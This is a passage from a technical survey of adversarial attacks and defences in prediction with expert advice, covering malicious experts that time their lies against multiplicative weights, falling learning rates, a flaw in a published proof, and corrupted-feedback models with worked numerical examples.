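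A threshold at one half is thus enough to cause the largest long-run loss. Etesami and colleagues suggest proving that the attacker's value function is convex as a first step toward settling whether the best attack in a game of fixed length also always has a threshold. Whatever the answer, for equal starting weights and ε = 1/e, the best attack causes less than one unit more total loss than the two-weight attack.

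## March 2020: smaller weight changes as a defence

The two-weight attack keeps the learner's loss above 1 − μ per round as long as the penalty factor stays fixed. In the same paper, Bayraktar and colleagues proposed defending against it by changing the weights less and less as the game goes on. The attack exploits the fall in the malicious expert's relative weight after a contradicted lie, and a milder penalty makes that fall smaller. But the learner then takes longer to discount an expert that lies every time.

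### A fixed rate for a known horizon

The trade-off is easiest to see when the learner knows the number of rounds N and picks one learning rate η for the whole game. With equal starting weights, no online attack can cause an excess loss above F(0) + μ(1 − μ)DN, where F(0) is the most that always lying can do and D = (1 − ε)/(2(1 + ε)). When ε is close to 1, F(0) is about ln 2/η and D is about η/4. The excess loss is therefore at most about

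ln 2/η + μ(1 − μ)ηN/4.

The first term is the cost of discounting a liar slowly, and it shrinks as η grows. The second is what an attacker can gain by timing its lies and truths, and it grows with η. For N = 10,000 and μ = 0.5, the exact values are:

| Penalty factor ε | Learning rate η | Limit for always lying, F(0) | Gain from timing, μ(1 − μ)DN | Upper bound on excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
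| 1/e | 1 | 0.96 | 578 | 579 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 72.6 |
| 0.967 | 0.034 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 69.2 | 6.3 | 75.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 693 | 0.6 | 694 |

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = 2√(ln 2/(μ(1 − μ)N)). The excess loss is then at most about √(μ(1 − μ)N ln 2), which is 42 in this example, or 0.8% of the honest baseline of 5,000. An attacker can come close to this limit, causing an excess loss of about 41, by following the two-weight attack for about 9,670 rounds and then lying to the end.

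The learner doesn't need to know μ to benefit. Since μ(1 − μ) is largest at μ = 0.5, a learner that uses the best rate for μ = 0.5 keeps the excess loss below 42 for every other accuracy. At μ = 0.9, the limit with this rate is about 29, compared with 25 for the best rate for μ = 0.9.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved that the worst-case regret of multiplicative weights is √(N ln K/2) for K experts and N rounds, which is about 59 for two experts and 10,000 rounds. This result assumes an adversary that controls every expert. A malicious expert does less damage at μ = 0.5 because the weights change only when it disagrees with the honest expert. Whatever it answers, that happens in only half of the rounds on average.

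A rate η chosen for one game length gives a worse upper bound at another. If the learner sets η for 10,000 rounds and the game lasts a million, the upper bound at μ = 0.5 is about 2,100, compared with 416 for a rate chosen for a million rounds.

### A rate that falls as the game goes on

Bayraktar and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the rate depend on the round number t:

η_t = √(8 ln 2/t).

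An error multiplies an expert's weight by 0.095 in round 1, by 0.79 in round 100 and by 0.977 in round 10,000. The learner doesn't need N, μ or the identity of the malicious expert.

Their proof relies on a theorem from *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For two experts with equal starting weights, the theorem limits the learner's regret after N rounds to

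2√((N/2) ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8).

This holds for every possible sequence of answers and outcomes, so it holds whatever the malicious expert does. The better expert's loss is never larger than the honest one's, so the learner's loss exceeds the honest expert's by no more than this amount in any single game. Since the honest expert loses (1 − μ)N on average, the learner's expected loss is at most

(1 − μ)N + 2√((N/2) ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8).

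For N = 10,000, the last two terms add up to 118. They grow only with √N, so the extra loss per round shrinks to zero and the long-run loss per round is 1 − μ.

The same theorem limits the learner's loss to the malicious expert's own loss plus 118. To cause any excess loss, the malicious expert must therefore make nearly as many errors as the honest expert, or more.

Bayraktar and colleagues call the adaptive algorithm asymptotically optimal for the learner. They prove that the loss per round tends to 1 − μ, but they don't rule out a learner that does better. A short argument rules this out for μ of at least 0.5. Suppose that fair coin tosses decide the outcomes and that the malicious expert answers by tossing a separate coin. The honest expert's answer is then the only useful information, and no learner can use it to get an expected loss per round below 1 − μ.

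### Two update rules that differ when the rate falls

The proof is flawed because the theorem covers a different algorithm from the one in the March 2020 preprint. The preprint uses what we can call the step rule, which multiplies each expert's current weight by e^(−η_t) if the expert erred in round t. The theorem covers a learner that recomputes every weight from scratch before each round, setting it to e^(−η_t × total errors so far), which we can call the total-loss rule.

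The two rules give identical weights when the rate is fixed, since multiplying by e^(−η) once per error is the same as raising e^(−η) to the number of errors. If the rate falls over time, the weights differ because the step rule penalises each error at the rate in force when it happened, while the total-loss rule applies each new rate to all past errors.

Suppose the honest expert errs alone in round 1, the malicious expert errs alone in round 100, and they agree in every other round. The total-loss rule gives them equal weights because their total losses are equal. The step rule lowers the logarithm of the honest expert's weight by 2.355 for its error in round 1, but lowers the logarithm of the malicious expert's weight by only 0.235 for its error in round 100, so the malicious expert ends up with about eight times as much weight.

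### Truth first, then lies

An attacker can exploit the step rule by telling the truth while errors are expensive and lying once they have become cheap. (This calculation and the ones below that apply it are not from the published papers.) Rates of the form c/√t add up to about 2c√m over the first m rounds. If the malicious expert tells the truth throughout those rounds, the honest expert errs in a share 1 − μ of them. The logarithm of the ratio between their weights then moves in the malicious expert's favour by about

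2c(1 − μ)√m.

If the malicious expert lies from then on, the honest expert contradicts a share μ of the lies, and by round N the logarithm has moved back by about

2cμ(√N − √m).

The two amounts are equal when √m = μ√N, so m = μ²N. The malicious expert can therefore tell the truth for the first μ²N rounds, lie in all the others, and keep most of the weight almost until the end. The learner loses almost nothing in the truthful rounds and nearly 1 per round after that, for a total loss of about (1 − μ²)N. The constant c cancels, so changing it doesn't help the learner in a long game.

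With μ = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the malicious expert tells the truth for the first 2,500 rounds, while the honest expert makes about 1,250 errors. The learner's total loss in this phase is below 1. At the end of the phase, the logarithm of the weight ratio is about 116 in the malicious expert's favour. The malicious expert then lies for the remaining 7,500 rounds. The honest expert contradicts about 3,750 of these lies, but each contradiction lowers the logarithm by only 0.047 at first and 0.024 at the end. The malicious expert finishes with 7,500 errors and the honest expert with about 5,000, yet the learner still gives them similar weights.

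The learner loses about 7,400 in this game. This is a little below (1 − μ²)N = 7,500 because chance sometimes exhausts the malicious expert's credit early. A learner that kept the fixed penalty factor 1/e would lose at most 5,579, so under the step rule the proposed defence makes the learner far more vulnerable. The long-run losses per round are:

| Honest expert's accuracy μ | Share of truthful rounds | Honest expert alone | Best online attack on fixed ε = 1/e | Truth-then-lie attack on the step rule |
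|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.500 | 0.558 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.300 | 0.349 | 0.510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.190 |

The last column equals 1 − μ², the upper bound that Bayraktar and colleagues proved for fixed penalty factors. When the step rule uses their falling rates, an attacker can reach this bound.

The attack is also offline, since the malicious expert decides in advance when to switch. Etesami and colleagues proved that an offline attacker can gain little over always lying when the penalty factor is fixed. Under the step rule, an offline attacker gains an amount proportional to N.

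The attacker also does not need a precise estimate of μ. Let a be the share of rounds in which it tells the truth at the start. The attack does harm for any a between 0 and μ. If a is below μ², the attacker's influence runs out early and the excess loss is about a(1 − μ)N/μ. If a is above μ², it tells the truth for longer than necessary and the excess loss is about (μ − a)N. Over 10,000 rounds, an attacker that plans for μ = 0.5 when the true accuracy is 0.8 still adds about 625 to a baseline loss of 2,000, although the right choice of a would have added 1,600. The same mistake makes the ratio policy almost completely ineffective against a fixed penalty factor.

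The abstract of the January 2021 journal version repeats the claim that an adaptive multiplicative weights algorithm is asymptotically optimal. This holds for the total-loss rule but not for the step rule.

### The same failure in mirror descent

Researchers in online optimization already knew of this weakness in a more general form. The step rule is a special case of mirror descent, a family of methods that adjust the current weights slightly at each update in the direction that reduces the latest losses. The total-loss rule is a special case of follow-the-regularized-leader, also called dual averaging, which computes each update from the original weights and the sum of all past losses.

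*Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) gives a sequence of losses on which the step rule with rates 1/√t has regret of at least N/6 over N rounds, for any N of at least 120. One expert earns a reward of 1 in each of the first N/3 rounds, and a second expert earns 1 in each of the remaining rounds, so the second ends with twice the reward of the first. But the first expert earned its reward while the rates were high, and the second expert's share of the weight never gets above 1/5 after the rewards switch to it.

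This example follows the same pattern as the truth-then-lie attack, except that its adversary sets the losses of both experts. In the truth-then-lie attack, the malicious expert controls only its own answers, so it relies on the honest expert's random mistakes for its early credit. By the square-root calculation above, the switch in the example could come as early as N/4 and the first expert would still be ahead almost to the end. The fraction 1/4 matches μ² at μ = 0.5.

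The usual regret bound for mirror descent with falling rates doesn't rule this out, because it depends on the largest possible distance between the learner's weights and any fixed choice of expert. For multiplicative weights, the distance to the honest expert is ln(1/w), where w is that expert's share of the weight. This distance is ln 2, or about 0.69, at the start of the game and about 116 after the 2,500 truthful rounds in the example. It can grow without limit in longer games, which makes the bound useless.

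Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020) compared the two families in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*. With a fixed rate, both satisfy exactly the same regret bound. With rates proportional to 1/√t, dual averaging has regret within a multiple of √N, while mirror descent can have regret proportional to N. They note that one might expect the two methods to perform alike in all settings, and that earlier work seemed to overlook this difference.

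### How well the total-loss rule holds up

Under the total-loss rule, the truth-then-lie attack adds almost nothing to the learner's loss. After 2,500 truthful rounds at μ = 0.5, the honest expert has made about 1,250 more errors than the malicious one. When the malicious expert starts lying, the honest expert contradicts half of the lies. Each contradicted lie closes this gap by one, so the two experts are level after about 2,500 lies. From round 5,000 the learner follows the honest expert. The learner loses almost nothing in the first 2,500 rounds, about 2,500 in the next 2,500, and about 2,500 in the last 5,000. The total is about 5,000, the same as with the honest expert alone.

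The best attack on this rule does somewhat more damage, but much less than the published limit of 118. Fang and colleagues' bound for dual averaging limits the regret to ln 2/η_(N+1) plus a term for each round, which is zero when the experts agree and at most η_t/8 when they disagree. At μ = 0.5 they disagree in half of the rounds on average, so for N = 10,000 the expected excess loss is at most 29.4 + 29.2, or about 59. An attacker that keeps the net penalty count at 0 or 1 until about 500 rounds before the end, and then lies in every round, causes an expected excess loss of about 57.

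These are excess losses for μ = 0.5:

| Rounds N | Best online attack on fixed ε = 1/e | Published limit for falling rates | Tighter limit, total-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 58.2 | 37.5 | 18.4 |
| 10,000 | 578 | 118 | 58.7 |

The tighter limit shows that falling rates already help a little at 100 rounds when μ = 0.5, whereas the published limit shows a benefit only in games longer than about 400 rounds. Not knowing the horizon still weakens the learner's guarantee, since the limit of 59 is about √2 times the 42 it could guarantee with the right fixed rate.

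The preprint's recursion for the best attack on the adaptive algorithm also needs correcting. It ties the learning rate to the number of rounds left, so the weight changes would grow towards the end of the game. This error doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't use the recursion. For the total-loss rule, the correct recursion is as easy to compute as the one for a fixed penalty factor. The malicious expert's relative weight before round t is 1/(1 + e^(η_t x)), which depends only on t and the net penalty count x, so a table of N² entries is again enough. Under the step rule, the weights also depend on when each error happened, so a table indexed by x and t would not work.

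### Repairing the step rule

Fang and colleagues repair mirror descent with a technique they call stabilization, which mixes a little of the starting weights into each update. In one version, the learner applies the step rule and then multiplies the logarithm of every weight by η_(t+1)/η_t. If the starting weights are equal, this rescales all past penalties to the new rate, so the repaired step rule is identical to the total-loss rule.

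Another version mixes the weights instead of their logarithms. After round 1,000, the learner would take about 0.05% of the new weights from the starting weights, so neither of the two experts could have a share below 0.025%. An expert at that minimum would need about 110 contradicted lies from its rival to catch up at the current learning rate. Without any mixing, if the malicious expert had been truthful for 1,000 rounds at μ = 0.5, the honest expert would need nearly 1,000 contradicted lies to catch up, and more as the learning rate falls.

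An older method is the doubling trick, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used in 1997. The learner divides the game into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, resets the weights at the start of each block, and uses a fixed learning rate suited to the block's length. Fang and colleagues point out that this is also a form of stabilization, in which the learner rarely returns to the starting weights but goes all the way back when it does. It is safe against the truth-then-lie attack because the weight an expert gains in one block doesn't carry over to the next. But each reset also gives the malicious expert its starting weight back. With the best rate for each block, the bounds on the excess loss add up to about 2.4 times the bound for a learner that knew the total number of rounds in advance.

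*Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021) repairs mirror descent in another way. Its regret bound depends on the distance from the starting weights to the best choice instead of the largest distance between any two points, so Orabona and Pál's counterexamples don't apply to it.

### Limits of the defence

None of these methods detects or removes the malicious expert. In the attack that causes an excess loss of 57, the malicious expert holds between 48% and 50% of the weight from round 1,000 until it begins its final run of lies. Its share stays this high because its record is about as good as the honest expert's. Smaller weight changes only limit how much the attacker can gain from timing its errors.

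The honest expert's mistakes also still add to the learner's loss. At μ = 0.5, they account for 5,000 of the roughly 5,059 it can lose over 10,000 rounds. If no expert is good, the guarantee has no practical value. For example, when the only two experts are malicious and both lie in every round, the learner loses 1 per round but has zero regret, because the best expert also loses 1 per round.

The defence also fails to exploit an expert that always lies. A learner could avoid all mistakes by reversing that expert's predictions, but the total-loss rule gradually ignores the expert and ends up with the honest expert's error rate. The rule also assumes that the learner observes every true outcome, since corrupted feedback weakens what any choice of learning rates can guarantee.

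## 2017 to 2021: more than two experts

The exact results so far cover one honest and one malicious expert. With K experts of equal starting weight, the malicious expert begins with only 1/K of the total weight. A few papers have studied how much harm it can still do, alone or with accomplices.

### From one count to many

With more than two experts, the attacker has to track a separate net penalty count x_i against each honest expert i, rather than the single count needed with two. The attacker's relative weight is then 1/(1 + Σ ε^(−x_i)), where the sum runs over the honest experts.

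Etesami and colleagues extend their model in this way, with a separate accuracy for each honest expert. The recursion for the best online attack still works, but its table grows quickly. With K experts, there are (k + 1)^K − k^K possible combinations of counts after k rounds. For two experts this is the familiar 2k + 1. After 100 rounds, there are 201 combinations for two experts and about 510 million for five.

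If all honest experts have the same accuracy μ, a lie told at a given relative weight does as much immediate damage as it does with two experts, but the attacker loses influence more often. Against one honest expert of accuracy 0.5, the attacker loses no influence on half of its lies, because the honest expert errs too. Against four such experts who err independently, it loses no influence only when all four err, which happens in one round out of 16.

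Suppose μ = 0.5, ε = 1/e and the malicious expert holds a fifth of the weight. After a lie, its relative weight averages 0.142 if one honest expert holds the rest, and 0.124 if four honest experts share it equally. Two lies in a row therefore cause an excess loss of 0.171 with one honest expert and 0.162 with four.

### The mean-field model

Truong simplified the problem for large groups with a mean-field approximation, a technique that replaces many similar parts of a system with their average. It assumes that the honest experts err independently and all have accuracy μ. In a very large group, a share of almost exactly μ is right in each round, so the honest experts' total weight shrinks by the same factor every time:

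m = μ + (1 − μ)ε.

The group thus acts like one virtual expert whose behaviour is no longer random. When the malicious expert lies, the ratio of its weight to the group's changes by a factor of ε/m, which is below 1, and when it tells the truth, the ratio changes by a factor of 1/m, which is above 1.

Truong proves that the best policy in this model is to lie in every round, even though the loss is absolute and later losses count in full. The proof is the same backward argument as for logarithmic loss, except for the comparison between the two orders of a lie and a truth. Here lying first causes more loss by

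ρ − (1 − μ)ρ_L − μρ_T,

where ρ_L and ρ_T are the malicious expert's relative weights after one lie and after one truth. Truong shows that this difference is positive for every ρ.

In the two-expert game, whether an attacker does more damage by lying first or by telling the truth first depends on its starting weight ρ. At ρ = 0.2, with μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, an attacker that plans one lie and one truth does 0.022 more damage by telling the truth first. In the mean-field model, where it faces a large crowd of honest experts, it does 0.007 more by lying first. With only one honest expert, that expert's error can raise a truthful attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.405 in one round, and the attacker can then lie at the higher weight. Against the crowd, telling the truth always raises its weight to 0.268, which isn't enough to make up for delaying the lie.

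### How little one attacker can do to a crowd

The mean-field model also has a simple limit on the damage, which Truong does not derive. As in the proof of the learner's general guarantee, a round with loss ℓ multiplies the total weight by 1 − (1 − ε)ℓ. If ℓ equals the honest error rate 1 − μ, this factor is exactly m. Because the logarithm is concave,

ln(1 − (1 − ε)ℓ) ≤ ln m − (1 − ε)(ℓ − (1 − μ))/m.

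Summed over N rounds, the left side is the logarithm of the final total weight divided by the starting total K. The final total is at least the honest experts' weight, (K − 1)m^N. Rearranging gives, for every attack,

excess loss ≤ m ln(K/(K − 1)) / (1 − ε).

The number of rounds has dropped out, and the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. For μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, the values are:

| Honest experts | 4 | 20 | 100 |
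|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss from always lying, mean-field model | 0.234 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| Upper limit for any attack, mean-field model | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

Truong's simulation gave a similar result. In games of 20 rounds with 2 to 20 honest experts of accuracy 0.5, a malicious expert that always lied caused more loss than one that answered at random. The gap narrowed as the number of honest experts grew, and both losses approached 10, the baseline when all experts are honest.

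### Where the average stops working

Truong also proves that, for a fixed number of rounds, the loss from always lying approaches the loss from the best attack as the number of honest experts goes to infinity. If all experts start with equal weights, this result is nearly trivial, because the malicious expert's share of the total weight tends to zero in every round and all attacks become equally harmless. The theorem is informative only if the malicious expert's starting share stays fixed as the number of honest experts grows.

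The error bounds in the proof are also useful only when the number of experts is far above e^(2N), where N is the number of rounds. For the 20 rounds of the simulation, e^(2N) is about 2 × 10^17.

A sharper proof could lower this figure, but the number of honest experts required would still grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The mean-field model uses the average of ε^(number of errors) over all honest experts, and a few very lucky ones dominate that average. With μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, most of it comes from experts that err in about 27% of rounds instead of 50%. After 100 rounds, only about one expert in 430,000 has a record that good. A group of 20 or even 1,000 almost certainly contains none, so its total weight is far below the value used in the model.

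Instead, the honest experts' error counts drift apart, and the one with the fewest errors ends up with most of the honest experts' total weight. The attacker then faces something close to the two-expert game, where telling the truth some of the time helps it again. It can lie whenever it has no more errors than the best honest expert so far, and tell the truth otherwise. This keeps its error count equal to the best honest expert's or one above it, even when a different honest expert becomes the best.

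While one honest expert is clearly ahead, the attack reduces to the two-weight case and causes the same extra loss of 0.058 per round at μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e. Near-ties between honest experts interrupt it, but they take up a smaller share of the rounds as the game gets longer. So if the penalty factor stays fixed, adding honest experts of equal accuracy delays the damage but does not lower its long-run rate. Smaller weight changes still help. With a well-chosen learning rate, the upper bound on regret over 10,000 rounds rises only from 59 for two experts to 90 for five.

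### Four honest experts in simulation

Etesami and colleagues tested whether a two-expert model can represent a larger group. They simulated one online attacker and four honest experts, all with equal starting weights and ε = 1/e. In the two-expert model they gave the attacker a starting weight of 0.2, the same share as in the group of five, and gave the single honest expert the average accuracy of the four.

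They tried two sets of accuracies for the four honest experts, both averaging 0.5. All four had accuracy 0.5 in one set, and the accuracies in the other were 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. For each game they drew the honest experts' answers at random and let the attacker choose its best policy, then averaged the learner's loss over 100 runs.

With equal accuracies, the five-expert loss was very close to the two-expert loss. The long-run argument implies this, because in both models the attacker ends up playing against one leading expert of accuracy 0.5. However, the simulation could miss a small difference. In a 100-round game, chance alone would give an average over 100 runs a standard error of about 0.5, and the whole excess loss is only about 6.

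With unequal accuracies the gap was larger. Etesami and colleagues suggest that the best policy against such a group is hard to approximate with two experts. A simpler explanation is that one expert of average accuracy is a poor stand-in for the honest experts, because a multiplicative-weights learner moves its weight towards the best of them. After 100 rounds, the expert with accuracy 0.7 has made on average 10 fewer errors than the one with accuracy 0.6. At ε = 1/e, a difference of 10 errors makes its weight about 22,000 times as large.

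The honest baseline therefore falls from 0.5 per round at the start towards 0.3. If the attacker keeps level with the best expert, the long-run loss is about 0.35 per round, compared with 0.56 in a two-expert model whose honest expert has accuracy 0.5. The two-expert model should then overstate the loss by about 200 over 1,000 rounds. In a long game, giving its honest expert an accuracy of 0.7 would be a much better approximation.

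Etesami and colleagues still list a mean-field approximation for many experts as a question for future work, three years after Truong's result.

### Several corrupted experts and a shared coin

An attacker can also make up for a small starting share by controlling more experts. *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) studies this case in a different game, where the learner uses multiplicative weights to produce a shared coin flip. This is a random bit that a group of computers can use to reach agreement even if some of them misbehave.

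Each honest expert answers +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner outputs the sign of the weighted sum. Before each round, the adversary picks a hidden direction, +1 or −1, and tries to make the learner output the opposite. The learner then multiplies the weight of each expert whose answer matched the hidden direction by 1 + γ, and the weight of every other expert by 1 − γ. The game ends when the output matches the hidden direction, so the adversary tries to prolong the game rather than increase the learner's loss.

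The hidden direction serves as the true outcome, so each corrupted expert faces the usual tradeoff, in which lying can mislead the predictor but lowers the expert's weight. With several corrupted experts, the adversary can have some tell the truth while others lie.

Aggarwal and colleagues assume a greedy adversary, which in every round keeps as much weight as it can while still turning the output. Let S be the corrupted experts' total weight and G the weighted sum of the honest answers. If the hidden direction is +1, the adversary looks for a group of corrupted experts that can safely tell the truth, with

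the largest possible total weight below c = (S − G)/2.

Suppose all weights are 1, the adversary controls three experts, and three of the seven honest experts vote for the hidden direction while four vote against it. Then G = −1 and c = 2, so one corrupted expert can tell the truth while two lie. The weighted sum is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the game continues. If two corrupted experts told the truth, the sum would be 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which the learner counts as +1, and the game would end.

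This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the items with the largest total value that fit under a limit. The adversary can solve it by considering the corrupted experts one at a time and, for each limit, recording the larger of the best total with that expert and the best total without it. Aggarwal and colleagues give the running time per round as O(τ), where τ is the number of corrupted experts, but this treats c as a constant. With equal weights and G near zero, c is about τ/2, so the table of totals has on the order of τ² entries. The method also requires rounding the weights to multiples of a fixed unit.

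### "Adaptive" in the coin-flip study

Aggarwal and colleagues call an adversary non-adaptive if it chooses which experts to corrupt before the game, and adaptive if it chooses them during the game. Both kinds see the current weights and the honest experts' current answers before deciding who lies in each round. Both are therefore online attackers in the terms used for a single malicious expert, but they have more information than the online attacker in the earlier models.

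The adaptive adversary starts with no corrupted experts. When the experts it controls can't change the predictor's output, it searches for the smallest set of additional experts that could. This search is slow because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 experts from 100. The adversary can also flip the answers of up to √K honest experts in any round without taking them over.

In the simulations, a tenth of the experts were corrupted, γ was √(log K/K), and each plotted point averaged 20 runs. Without corrupted experts, the learner needed fewer than two rounds on average. Against the non-adaptive adversary, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to K. With 1,000 experts, the corrupted experts' total weight rose for about 11 rounds and then fell.

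Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the early rise to the greedy strategy. But the adversary can usually do no better than change its total weight by about γ|G|. The weight goes up when the honest majority opposes the hidden direction and down when the majority agrees with it. Because the honest answers are fair coin flips, these changes nearly cancel on average, and the early rise may be due to chance variation across 20 runs.

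The adaptive adversary could be simulated only with small groups. The number of rounds rose sharply once there were more than 13 experts, but the paper conjectures that it is still linear in K. At that size, a tenth of the group is about one expert, while the adversary may flip three honest answers per round, so the flips probably cause most of the delay.

They compare their linear estimate favourably with a proven bound of order K³ for Byzantine agreement, the general problem of reaching agreement when some participants behave arbitrarily. That bound covers every adversary, whereas the linear estimate comes from simulations of one greedy strategy, which they don't claim is the strongest.

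The number of corrupted experts matters far more here than how cleverly they attack. With 1,000 experts of equal weight, 100 corrupted ones can change the first output in all but about 0.04% of games. A single corrupted expert can change it only when the honest experts' vote is almost tied, and would lengthen the game from 2 rounds to about 2.1 on average.

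## 2020 to 2026: when the feedback itself is corrupted

In the models so far, the malicious expert can lie only about the current item. The learner then sees the true outcome, so it penalises experts only for actual errors. Since 2020, several papers have studied models in which an adversary falsifies the losses that the learner sees after each round, but the learner still incurs the true losses.

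Suppose one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, and the adversary reports no error for either in the first 100 rounds. The learner can't tell them apart, so it keeps their weights equal and loses 50. With accurate feedback and ε = 1/e, it would have lost less than 1.

The corruption budget C limits how much the adversary can falsify. Reporting a loss of 1 as 0, or the reverse, uses one unit. The models differ in whether one budget covers all the experts or each expert has its own, which greatly affects how much damage a given C allows.

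### One budget for all experts

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies a mostly benign setting. The experts' true losses are random, with the same distribution in every round, and the best expert's average loss is lower than any other's by at least a gap Δ. The paper's example is a system that recommends content or advertisements, where malicious users distort the feedback but the operator cares about how well the system serves everyone else.

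The corruption budget C is the largest change to any expert's loss in each round, summed over all rounds. Falsifying fifty experts' losses in one round therefore uses no more of the budget than falsifying one expert's loss by the same amount.

The learner uses multiplicative weights with falling rates √(ln K/t), under the total-loss rule, which applies each new rate to all past losses. Amir and colleagues prove that its expected regret, measured on the true losses, is at most of order

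(ln K)/Δ + C,

however many rounds the game lasts. The learner needs to know neither C nor Δ.

The proof is simpler if the learner knows Δ and uses the fixed rate η = Δ/2. Let R be its expected regret on the true losses. Its regret on the reported losses is at most (ln K)/η plus η times the total weight it places, over all rounds, on experts other than the best. Each unit of that weight adds at least Δ to R, so the total weight is at most R/Δ and the second term is at most R/2. Falsification changes the regret by at most 2C. Therefore R ≤ 2(ln K)/Δ + R/2 + 2C, which gives R ≤ 4(ln K)/Δ + 4C.

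No learner can avoid the term C. If the good expert is chosen at random and the adversary hides all errors for the first C rounds, as in the example with two experts, any learner loses C/2 on average.

The step rule, which leaves old penalties at their old rates, does worse. Suppose that Δ = 0.1 and that for the first 100 rounds the adversary reports the better of two experts as always wrong and the other as always right. Suppose also, for a rough estimate, that the learner follows whichever expert has more weight. Under the total-loss rule, the better expert is then 100 reported errors behind and gains 0.1 per round, so it catches up after another 1,000 rounds. By then the learner has followed the worse expert for 1,100 rounds, for an extra loss of about 110.

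Under the step rule, the square-root calculation used for the truth-then-lie attack gives a regret of about 1,210, with the better expert catching up only around round 12,100. Amir and colleagues prove that this kind of corruption can cause regret of order C/Δ under the step rule, instead of C. In their simulations, the step rule did better without corruption but much worse with it.

### A separate budget for each expert

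*Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, 2025) gives the adversary more freedom. The true losses no longer have to be random, and the adversary may falsify each expert's losses by up to C in total. It can falsify different experts' losses in different rounds, up to K × C rounds in all. However, at least one expert must have no true losses. The goal is to keep the learner's total true loss small.

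The best loss a learner can guarantee is of order C log K. An example with eight experts and C = 10 shows why it can't be lower. In the first ten rounds, four experts chosen at random are always wrong, but the adversary reports no errors. Whatever the learner does, it loses 5 on average. The adversary then reports those four experts' errors honestly, after which those experts are useless to the learner, and hides the errors of two of the remaining four for ten rounds. In the final ten rounds, it hides the errors of one of the last two. The learner loses 15 on average over the 30 rounds, although one expert was always right and the adversary falsified no expert's losses more than ten times. In general, the learner loses about (C/2) log₂ K to this attack.

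A learner that knows C can get within a constant factor of this with a simple elimination rule. It removes every expert whose reported losses exceed C and follows one of the others at random. The perfect expert always survives, because its reported losses come only from falsification. Any other expert can have a true loss of at most 2C + 1 before the learner removes it. The last such expert to go shares the weight with at least one other expert, the one before it with at least two, and so on. The learner's total loss is therefore at most

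(2C + 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

which is about 36 for eight experts and C = 10.

### How falsified feedback defeats a fixed rate

Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate can do much worse. Papagiannis and colleagues show that an adversary can force a loss of order ηC²/log K, provided that K is at least C. An example with 100 experts, C = 100 and ε = 1/e shows how. Expert 1 is the perfect expert. The adversary first ruins its record, then lets the others take turns as the learner's favourite:

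| Stage | Rounds | Experts that err | Experts the adversary reports as wrong | Learner's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 100 | none | expert 1 | 0 |
| Expert 2 gains weight | 5 | all except expert 1 | all except experts 1 and 2 | 5 |
| Expert 2 errs unseen | 95 | expert 2 | none | 57 |
| Expert 2 loses its lead | 5 | expert 2 | expert 2 | 1 |

The opening multiplies expert 1's weight by e^(−100), so the learner ignores it for a long time. In the next five rounds, the adversary reports the errors of every expert except expert 2, which leaves expert 2 with about 60% of the weight. Expert 2 then errs for 95 rounds while the adversary reports that every expert is right, so the weights don't change and the learner loses 0.6 per round. By then, the adversary has used up the budget for expert 2. The last five rounds bring expert 2's weight back to the same level as the others, and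 the adversary repeats the process with expert 3.

Each turn lowers the other experts' weights by a factor of e^5 relative to expert 1's, so expert 1 catches up after 20 turns. By then the learner has lost about 1,270 in 2,200 rounds. Its reported loss is only about 112, well within its usual guarantee. The elimination rule would have lost at most 842.

The difference widens as C grows. With C = 200, the adversary can complete 40 longer turns and the learner loses about 4,950, while the limit for the elimination rule only doubles to about 1,680. For any fixed rate η, one turn takes about (ln K)/η reported errors to set up, so the adversary can complete about ηC/ln K turns, and the learner loses at least C/2 in each.

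The published construction omits the last stage of each turn, and the argument fails without it. Experts that have already had their turn keep their advantage and tie with the current favourite. By the 20th turn, the favourite holds only about 5% of the weight instead of 60%, so its hidden errors do little damage. Adding the missing stage restores the bound.

For η = 1, Papagiannis and colleagues also prove an upper bound of order C² + C log K, so the attack is close to the worst possible.

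This example also shows how much the definition of C matters. Under the measure that Amir and colleagues use, the same attack has C = 2,100 because the adversary falsifies something in all but 100 of the rounds, and a loss of 1,270 is unremarkable for a C that large.

### Choosing the rate when C is known

In 2026, the same three researchers and Jin Sima extended these results. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, prove that for any fixed rate η the learner's true loss is at most of order

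(ln K)/η + ηC² + C ln K.

The proof starts from the loss on the reported record and adds the errors that the adversary hides. Each hidden error adds loss in proportion to the share of the weight held by the expert that makes it, so the total hidden loss is at most C times the sum of the experts' peak shares. An expert's peak share is the largest share of the weight it ever holds.

The experts' shares always add up to 1, but their peaks can add up to more because different experts can peak at different times. In the example, 20 experts reach 60% one after another, so their peaks alone add up to 12. Sima and colleagues show that the sum of the peaks is at most about ln K + ηC. With η = 1/C, this sum can't be much more than ln K, and every term in their bound is then of order C ln K.

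A low rate of η = 1/C works because even the whole budget changes an expert's weight little. With C = 100 and η = 0.01, reporting the perfect expert as wrong 100 times reduces its weight only to 37% of what it was. Hiding 100 errors by another expert makes its weight only 2.7 times what it would have been, so the adversary can no longer make one expert in a hundred dominate the learner's predictions.

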